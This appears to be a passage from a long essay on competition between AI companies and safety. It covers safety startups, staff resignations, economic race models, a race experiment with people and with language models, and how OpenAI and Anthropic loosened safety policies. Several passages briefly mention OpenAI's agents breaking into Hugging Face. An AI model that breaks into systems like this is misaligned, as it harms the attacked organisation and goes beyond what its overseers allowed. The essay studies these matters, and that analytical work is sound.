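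In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, Petersson describes the practical difficulties of founding a safety company. He co-founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents on tasks such as running a vending machine business, and went through Y Combinator. The company's first idea failed, but it had revenue three weeks after changing direction, largely thanks to introductions from other people in AI safety. Most of its customers are researchers, and few researchers have much money, so he advises founders with similar customers to charge more.

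A small market is a problem for investors. If 40 organisations each paid $500,000 a year for tests for dangerous AI behaviour, a startup that won all of them would have sales of $20 million a year. That could support a good small company, but a venture capital fund expects most of its startups to fail and needs a few enormous successes to make up for them. Its partners will press the founders to find a bigger market, and a founder whose company is running out of money can hardly refuse.

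Frontier companies are the obvious bigger customers for a safety startup, which can easily adapt its skills to what they want. A test of an AI agent consists of a simulated task and a program that scores the result. A reinforcement learning environment has the same two parts, but developers use the score to train the model as well as evaluate it. A startup that builds simulated offices to test whether agents behave well can therefore sell very similar simulations that teach agents to do office work.

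Petersson accepts some risk of this kind. He describes a founder's impact as magnitude (how much the company changes the world) multiplied by direction (whether the change is good). He knows that growing quickly makes it harder to hire only people who share the mission and gives votes to investors who put profit first. He still thinks many people who care about safety worry too much about direction and so achieve too little. But his formula also gives a reason to worry about direction, since a company that drifts the wrong way does ten times the harm if it is ten times larger.

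Founders can register their company as a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against investors' returns. This protects directors who want to put safety first but doesn't require them to. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, now sets the pace of the race.

### Does the field need more founders?

Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field gives too much status to researchers and writers and too little to people who build organisations. He writes that applications to mentor at MATS were growing by 50% a year, but the number of working researchers was growing by only 25%. At 25% a year, the field would be about six times as large after eight years. Kidd wants it to be 10 to 100 times as large, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year over the same period. He notes that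 frontier companies were doubling or tripling in size each year.

Kidd admits he has a stake in the matter. His argument resembles Hobbhahn's from 2023, but he puts more of the blame on culture. He thinks the field must make a deliberate effort to attract founders, because people who worry about catastrophe tend to be cautious and theoretical, while successful founders tend to be comfortable with risk.

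Habryka answered that the main examples of AI safety founders are the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. He next thought of Mechanize, which three employees of the research group Epoch AI started in 2025. Epoch AI studies trends in AI, and many people in the safety field relied on its work. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces and training data that frontier companies can use, and its stated aim is to automate the entire economy.

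Habryka wants more people to start organisations, but he objects to simply encouraging young people to found something. He argues that safety organisations mostly lack the customers who correct an ordinary startup's mistakes, so they depend much more on founders who understand the problem well enough to notice when they are doing harm. He expects that such encouragement would lead many young people to end up selling loosely safety-related training environments to frontier companies, which he guesses makes things worse.

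Kidd replied that he had other founders in mind, such as those of METR, Apollo and the interpretability startup Goodfire. He knew of only two startups from the safety field that sold training environments, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. Habryka said it was too early to count, because such environments had only just become very profitable, and he predicted many more of these startups within a year or two.

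Counting organisations can't settle the matter either, because their influence varies so much. If Mechanize automated a large part of the economy, it could easily outweigh 150 small nonprofits. Another participant in the discussion argued, though, that even training environments can be good on balance if they teach models to lie less and respect security rules. Whether a startup helps or harms may depend on which behaviour its environments reward.

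The two also disagreed about whether fast growth lowers quality. MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025, and Kidd said that measures of technical skill had risen. Habryka replied that he would expect a lower acceptance rate if a programme had become a route to prestigious, well-paid jobs and was attracting people who wanted them. He claimed that half the participants couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival, which Kidd denied. Someone who had attended an early round and a recent one thought that quality had dropped slightly and that a few participants had hardly thought about the danger, but that most were very concerned about it.

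Another commenter recruited people into safety research through workshops from 2018 to 2020. His clearest example of changing someone's mind was a participant who seemed uninterested at first, then decided to work on AI safety. A few months later, that person took a job improving capabilities at OpenAI. One case can't show how often this happens, but programmes could find out by tracking where all their graduates work for several years and publishing the results.

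The same approach would work for startups. Researchers could track what share of a safety company's income comes from tests and monitoring and what share from training data. Habryka offered to bet on how some of the companies Kidd had praised would turn out, with a small panel to judge in five years. A panel couldn't determine what would have happened without these companies, but it could check whether they still sold what they had set out to sell.

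### Should safety researchers leave?

People who already work at frontier companies face a similar choice. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, the most cited computer scientist in the world, published an open letter to AI researchers titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He grants that employees have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He also rejects the argument that one company or country must win the race because the others can't be trusted. He thinks none of them is ready to build the systems they are racing toward safely.

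Bengio's letter is partly a recruiting appeal, because he has somewhere else for these people to go. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* reports that Canada and Germany gave it 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026. LawZero doesn't answer to shareholders, but like the early OpenAI, it is a nonprofit that hopes to raise billions more, and it will have to resist the pressures that changed OpenAI.

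Carlsmith agrees with much of Bengio's diagnosis. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and says that in a wiser world no company, Anthropic included, would be allowed to build superintelligence given what people know now. He joined Anthropic anyway, to help decide what character and values its models should have. In his view, someone can do good inside a company that does harm overall. Frontier companies are also unusually well placed to share evidence of danger and support regulation, which could help slow everyone down. He concedes that Anthropic already employs too large a share of the people who work on safety.

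The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against urging safety-minded people to quit AI companies regardless of what rivals do. As Mowshowitz summarises his reasoning in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, the outcome will depend on how careful the leading companies are, and they will be less careful if the people most worried about safety have left. Mowshowitz replies that resignations with public warnings make a pause more likely, and that "someone else would do it" doesn't excuse helping to build something that might kill everyone.

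Much of this dispute depends on how hard alignment is. Alexander puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a very well-run effort by the leading companies would succeed more than 90% of the time. On those figures, careful people inside the companies could prevent more than half of the danger. Habryka finds that optimism astonishing, because he doubts that any company could solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Someone who shares Habryka's view has much less reason to stay at one of these companies.

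How much difference a person makes by staying or leaving depends on how easily the company could replace her. If it could quickly hire someone as skilled and as worried about safety, she would do little to slow it by leaving or to make it safer by staying. Among people who are hard to replace, an engineer who makes models more capable can slow the company by leaving, but a safety researcher who leaves may only make its next model more dangerous.

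As with whole companies, we can't know what would have happened if an employee had chosen differently, but employees can look for signs of their influence. A researcher who stays can ask whether her team has ever delayed a release or changed how the company trained a model. Outsiders can check whether a company filled the jobs of people who resigned and whether it changed anything they had complained about. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and told Time that colleagues had accepted the race with something close to resignation. Within days, Amodei called for slower progress, but the Hugging Face break-in had already put every frontier company under pressure, so the timing is weak evidence of Coxon's influence.

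People inside a company may also find it hard to judge their own influence fairly. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* notes that Anthropic's stock market listing in November made many of its employees millionaires or billionaires. Bengio says he played down the risks for years so he could keep doing the work he loved. Carlsmith tried to guard against this before he joined Anthropic. He arranged his finances so he could afford to leave, and Anthropic agreed that he could publish his views on AI without its approval, except when writing about his work there. He said that losing the freedom to write as he wished would be a strong reason to quit.

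## What do economic models and experiments say racing does to safety?

Whether a careful newcomer makes its rivals more cautious or more hasty depends on what each of them stands to gain. The earlier example of a fifth company assumed the answer, but economists try to derive it with race models. They write down what each competitor can do and what it wants, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no competitor gains by changing only its own. These models can show when sensible people would take more risk than any of them wants, but they can't show how dangerous AI is, because the level of danger is an assumption the economists choose.

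### Why teams cut corners

The best-known race model, and one of the simplest, comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, then chooses a safety level $s$ from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ builds its AI first. That AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

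A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At an enmity of 0, teams don't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. When $\mu$ is large, skill mostly decides the race, because a team that drops every precaution adds only 1 to its score.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $s \times e$ to it. In exchange, it makes its own AI more dangerous by $\varepsilon$, which matters only if it wins, and it wins one time in $n$. The gain equals the cost when

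$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. Enmity makes winning more valuable, so it raises the gain from cutting corners. Extra teams lower the cost, because each team is less likely to be the one whose shortcuts matter.

Information changes the calculation. A team that knows it is weak can make up for it by taking more risk. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows, and in a close race that is very little. With $\mu$ set to 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

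| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

One exception is that extra teams make the race safer when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With $\mu$ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Another exception is that when enmity and $\mu$ are both low, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

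The model leaves out time, so each team decides once and can't slow down after seeing a rival do so. In the model, safety also means only the precautions that a team takes or skips, and doesn't include safety research.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. As more firms join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

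They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the danger is so high that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. As Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe too, so it may as well join and hope to win.

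A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it, a catastrophe costs every company 200, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Even for a company certain to win, building AGI is worth $0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 200 = -20$, so every company would prefer that nobody built it. But if four rivals are going ahead regardless, a fifth company that stays out expects to lose 80. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it expects to lose only 68.

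This could explain why some founders warn that AI may be catastrophic but build it anyway, and why they ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita points out that even a firm that isn't unusually public-spirited may support rules for the whole industry, because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. He and his colleagues also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

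In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, more resources can make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of them on safety. Limiting every company's computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in such a market.

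Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. In his model, a catastrophe hurts the competitor who waits as much as the one who deploys, so the harm doesn't affect either one's choice between waiting and deploying. Rational competitors may therefore deploy even when they expect to lose by it, and he calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes this region larger, and he doesn't expect smaller disasters to stop the race. He proposes holding whoever deploys liable for the harm and sharing the prize with whoever comes second.

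The invented example shows the same effect. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 400 instead of 200, the fifth company expects to lose 160 by staying out and 148 by joining, so joining is still better by 12. But this assumes that joining doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. If joining raises the chance from 40% to 45%, the company still joins when the loss is 200 (it expects to lose 79 instead of 80) but stays out when the loss is 400 (it would expect to lose 169 instead of 160). Tan's result therefore applies best to a competitor that believes its choice won't change what the others do and will add little danger.

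Models without that assumption give more hopeful results. Tan discusses one from 2025 by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two rivals can both hold back if the harm from misaligned AGI would outweigh the advantage of being first. He attributes the difference from his own model to timing, since their players decide before the race starts and his are already in it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which models two states that can race or pause, also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

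### When would companies slow down by themselves?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). They can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently cope with, rises at a fixed speed $g$. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

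A firm's profits grow at a rate of $\alpha$ for each unit of its own capability and shrink at $\beta$ for each unit of its rival's. Suppose safety advances at half of top speed, so $g = 0.5$, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. Both firms start at the threshold, and the rate of disaster is the same at any distance above it. They can race, or pace themselves by moving at the same speed as safety.

If both pace, each gives up half a unit of its own progress per period but is also spared half a unit of its rival's. The profit growth it loses is

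$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) = 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5 \text{ per period}$$

so pacing is worth it only if the rate of disaster is at least 0.5 per period, or about a 39% chance within one period. A leader whose rival will never slow down gives up more, because the rival keeps gaining on it:

$$(1-g)\,\alpha = 0.5 \times 2 = 1 \text{ per period}$$

Above that rate, even this leader would gain by holding back for a while. With the discount rate of 3 per period that Fudenberg and Koh use in their illustrations, each firm's total profits, as multiples of its starting profits per period, are as follows.

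| Rate of disaster per period | Both race | Both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Only pacing |

In the middle row, both firms would be about 16% better off if they both paced, but racing is also an equilibrium because a firm that expects its rival to race would only fall behind by slowing down. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, so a promise to pace that both believe could change the outcome without changing either firm's payoffs.

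If the firms have gone past the threshold, they may pause until safety catches up, but only if the wait is short. At a rate of 0.9, it must be shorter than about an eighth of a period. If the wait is longer, they prefer to keep racing because they would face the danger for too long while paused. A firm that has fallen behind its rival always races until it catches up, so the leader has to accept losing its lead before both can pace together.

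The firms in this model care only about profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would race in fewer situations.

Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, which lets it speed up secretly and build a lead before its rival reacts. At a disaster rate of 0.9, pacing survives in the example only if firms can hide their progress for no more than about 0.6 of a period. At a rate of 0.6, the limit is only about 0.09. To shorten the delay, Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators who work inside the companies, as METR's researchers did at Anthropic.

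This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model decide only once, so they can use the information only to choose how much safety to sacrifice. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other, so each has a reason to hold back as long as it can see the other doing so. Frontier AI companies are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, because they release models every few months and watch each other constantly. Publishing a company's progress could still do harm if nobody has agreed to slow down.

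### How much of the hurry comes from wanting to win?

Gan (2026) tries to measure the different pressures in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three companies go through a takeoff that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to put into capability research, while 5% always goes to safety. Moving slowly gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also means more months with systems that are already dangerous.

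The main inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The scenario assumes that at full speed, with half of all computing power going into capability research, takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. In surveys, AI researchers put the risk far lower, at a median of 5–10%.

Gan asks how much safer a month's delay would have to make takeoff before a company accepted it. The answer, which he calls the hurdle, is

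$$N r + \kappa (N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of companies, $r$ the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ how strongly an early arrival improves a company's chance of winning, and $\pi$ the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three companies and Gan's values, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month.

| Source of pressure | Size | Why it makes a company hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25% | Profits are worth more if they come sooner |
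| Shared hazard | 0.50% | Each company counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds |
| Contest | 7.5% | A company that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize |

A company with a 25% chance of getting through takeoff safely would accept another month of takeoff only if the extra time raised that chance to about 27%. If one rule set the same research share for all three companies, discounting would be their only remaining reason to avoid delay, and they would accept another month for a tiny improvement. Takeoff would then last 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

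Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then adjusts the size of the contest in this table until they choose to do so. The 7.5% is therefore whatever the other two pressures can't explain, not a measurement. It shows how much companies would have to value a lead to race that fast in such danger. On Gan's figures, a company a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, which seems believable, but nobody has estimated that probability from data.

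The contest's share of the danger also depends on the order in which the pressures are removed, because they multiply each other. Removing the contest first would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement from a common rule. If each company first had to count all the danger it adds, the chance would already be down to 33%, and removing the contest would account for only 39% of the improvement. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%. If takeoff at full speed instead has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, that average is 44%, so shared hazard matters more than the contest.

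Gan's results also depend heavily on how many companies there are. Two companies would take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five would put all the computing power they can into capability research and take less than 15 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe. In these figures, the total danger at any given speed is the same however many companies there are, so the increase comes entirely from faster racing.

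One company can't reduce the risk much alone. If one of the three cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what it would be if all three showed the same restraint. For the same reason, Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed under the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that sets no speed limit.

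In Gan's model, better safety research helps less than it would if companies kept their old speed, because they respond by speeding up. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed. But the companies would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, which would put the chance at 66%, cancelling about a quarter of the benefit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms have less to gain by running ahead of it. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether companies can see and respond to each other's moves, which they can't in Gan's model.

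Gan also finds that the race would slow if every company published its capability findings immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

### What people did in a simulated race

Race models assume that players work out their best move. To see what people really do, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished the experiment. Each played a company in a technology race against one other person. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which took them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which took them 1.5 steps. They also earned points in each round:

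| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth on it had a 20% chance of ending. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only a player who won or tied could have a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

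The prize is so large that even a tiny lead is worth a lot. In a nine-round race, two people who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, she wins the race and expects about 99 points even in the 90% group, while her rival gets 8.6. But if both always choose Unsafe in that group, each expects only about 7. The game therefore creates a race dynamic in which each player gains by being slightly less safe than the other, but both lose if they keep trying to be the less safe one.

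People chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han's main predictions, which they had registered in advance, failed. People were no safer at 90% than at 60%, and their taste for risk didn't predict their moves. The researchers had measured that taste beforehand by offering six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

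The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about twice as high if the rival had just done so. When both had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them correspondingly. A cautious player has as much reason as a bold one to match a rival who is about to win, and Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that the fear of falling behind drove unsafe choices more than a taste for risk did.

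That explanation makes sense, but the evidence for it is weaker than the study's title suggests. The link with being behind was barely significant in one version of the analysis ($p = 0.048$) and not significant in another ($p = 0.113$), and it didn't hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The link with the rival's last move was stronger, but it shrank by more than half and narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.057$) in the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout.

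The rules also give players who are behind a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Only winners can have a setback, so someone who expects to lose can take risks without penalty. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. The comparison with the 10% group is also uncertain, because the researchers added that group later and 69% of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

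### How language models played the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

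The models also varied much less than people did from one game to the next. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns. The human games included all 11, but every game by Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two, both of which began with a Safe move from each side. Although GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, more than half of its games fitted none of the patterns, so a similar average doesn't mean that a model plays like a person.

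Claude Opus 5 reacted to risk far more sharply than people did. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. A simulation by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players copy whichever strategies earn the most, gave similar results. With its main settings, players chose Unsafe 99% of the time at the lowest risk and 2% at the highest.

Instructions changed the models' play even more. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very bold, the share of Unsafe moves rose by 51 to 98 percentage points in the models they tested for this. Among people, a taste for risk had almost no correlation with Unsafe moves. In races with three to five players, adding rivals had no consistent effect on either of the two models tested.

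A language model may also play the game without keeping track of the race. When Pham and colleagues quizzed Qwen2.5-7B, an older, small model, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. The stronger models may do much better, but they weren't tested on this. Simulations with language models are a cheap way to find flaws in an experiment before running it, but we can't yet use them to predict how human executives would behave.

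### How much of this applies to real companies?

In most of these models, companies take less care when there are more rivals or when winning matters more. The direction of this effect probably holds for real companies, since the reasons for it don't depend on anything peculiar to the mathematics. The percentages can't be applied to real companies because they come from assumed levels of danger. In the experiment, people who could see the risk on their screens often took it anyway when a rival was close, though they were playing for a couple of pounds and had no colleagues, regulators or reputation to think about.

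In the experiment, only the player who took the risk could have a setback. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another company had to deal with the attack, and a real catastrophe could harm people with no stake in the race. This gives AI companies less selfish reason for caution than the players had. Other consequences may give them more, since a company can lose customers or face a lawsuit after an accident even if it is in second place.

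The models disagree about whether one company's restraint spreads to its rivals, which was the central claim of Anthropic's "race to the top". In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's example they slow down a little, but in Gan's model a modest slowdown by one company can also make its rivals speed up, if the prize is small compared with what every company gets by surviving. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether rivals slow down depends on what they expect. So a company can't cite economics in general to show that its caution will spread, or that it would be useless.

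Two facts about the industry would help decide which economic model fits. The first is how much a few months' lead is worth. If customers switch easily to the newest AI system, a lead brings less lasting advantage, and the contest is weaker than in Gan's calibration. The second is how quickly companies learn what their rivals have built but not released. Pacing has a much better chance if they usually find out within weeks than if they find out at the launch.

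None of this work can show whether faster capability progress helps safety research. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams only decide how many precautions to take. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms divide resources between safety and speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whether firms race or pause. Gan's equations allow safety research to become more productive as AI improves, but the calculations hold that productivity constant and use a fixed amount of research effort.

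These assumptions partly determine how useful a slowdown looks. If safety in Fudenberg and Koh's model advanced only while capabilities did, because researchers had learned all they could from existing systems, a pause would never let safety catch up. Similarly, in Gan's model, if safety researchers learn nothing as time passes, delay only prolongs the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the companies down.

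If researchers learn much more each month from stronger systems than from weaker ones, the best plan may be to move quickly at first and slow down near the end. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff, so extra time would help most then. But this plan would require companies to slow down when they were closest to the prize.

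## What has competition done to safety work inside AI companies?

Race models predict that companies will give up some safety to stay ahead. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic loosened several of their safety commitments, and they cited rivals' behaviour as a reason for two of the most important changes. Former employees of both companies describe constant hurry, but they have given few public examples of a company skipping a precaution because of a competitor.

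### Changes to the rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the dangerous abilities that the company tests for, such as helping people make biological weapons, and the protections that a model needs before release. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without instituting comparable safeguards". In practice, this would mean lowering them. OpenAI must first confirm that such a release has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

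OpenAI's reason for the provision was that someone else's careless release could make the world so much more dangerous that OpenAI's own precautions would do less good. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the provision as a response to changes in the industry. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to it.

The argument works better for misuse than for accidents. A terrorist who can already get help from a rival's unprotected model gains little if OpenAI's model becomes easier to misuse too. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to cause a disaster by itself. Suppose the rival's model has a 10% chance of causing one and OpenAI's has a 2% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is about 12%. If OpenAI relaxed its precautions until its own risk reached 8%, its model would still be safer than the rival's, but the combined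 chance would rise to about 17%. The condition about overall risk should rule out such a change, but OpenAI's leaders would judge that themselves, with oversight from a board committee.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously tied each level of capability to the protections needed to keep risk acceptable. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

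Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem", arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. But it also wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a race it expected, before keeping the promise had caused it to fall behind. In a statement that Firstpost quotes, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

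Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons besides competition: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest security requirements without government help. A company without rivals would have had the same problems with testing and security, but it could have waited until they were solved.

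Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a model that could greatly accelerate research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If all its serious competitors can make such a case for their own models, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is where race models predict the most danger. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it did not commit to doing so.

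The blogger thezvi regretted the loss of hard commitments but appreciated that Anthropic admitted it openly, which he thought much better than quietly changing the policy right before a release. Greenblatt had accused the company of doing that in May 2025. Anthropic narrowed the security part of its ASL-3 standard eight days before it announced that it was applying the standard. ASL-3 is a stricter set of protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, but after the change it excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone working secretly for a state.

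Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get around a model's safeguards by tricking the model than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal one. Greenblatt thought that group of employees might be larger than the company implied, because it might include everyone with access to systems that process a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He accepted that the weaker standard was defensible for weapons risks but thought it too weak for models that could automate AI research. The timing suggests that Anthropic wanted to meet its own standard by a deadline, but it doesn't show that a rival set that deadline.

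The table lists these changes alongside three smaller ones from Anthropic's change log, as updated in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Date | Company | What changed | Reason given | Did it cite rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full assessments after six months of improvements to a model instead of three | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones | No |
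| March 2025 | Anthropic | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Unnecessary complexity | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May lower protections if a rival releases a dangerous system without them | OpenAI's own protections would reduce risk less | Yes |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard covers fewer kinds of insider | Theft by insiders adds little risk | No |
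| February 2026 | Anthropic | No more promise to pause regardless of others | Collective action problem | Yes |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Sensitive information and a growing staff | No |

The companies mention rivals only where they discuss what to do if others are less careful. Competition may still have influenced the other four changes, because a company has little reason to write in a change log that it was in a hurry. The six changes also weren't necessarily all harmful. The October 2024 change, for example, may have improved the tests.

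### How long testers get

Anthropic had good reason to test less often. The three-month schedule made its teams put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. The company also still required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts efficiency gains as well as hardware, so a model that improved quickly enough could be reassessed early.

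OpenAI dealt with the same problem by automating tests. It wrote in its framework that it could now improve models "more often than ever" and needed tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment". Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. Slower investigations, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model, happen if an internal safety group asks for them. OpenAI promised to use outside evaluators for this deeper testing only "when available and feasible", so it can skip them if a launch is close.

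The Decoder noted that the framework appeared shortly after press reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's own wording partly supports those reports, because it describes tests designed for faster releases. A shorter review can be as good as a longer one if computers do the same checks more quickly, but it is likely to be worse at finding problems that nobody has written a test for, since people usually find those by spending time with a model.

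David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, oversaw reports for 12 major launches in three and a half years, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. That averages one every three and a half months. The gap was probably shorter by autumn 2026. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's most capable public model in early September, and the company planned to release its successor in October. Anthropic's releases in 2026 came less than three months apart on average.

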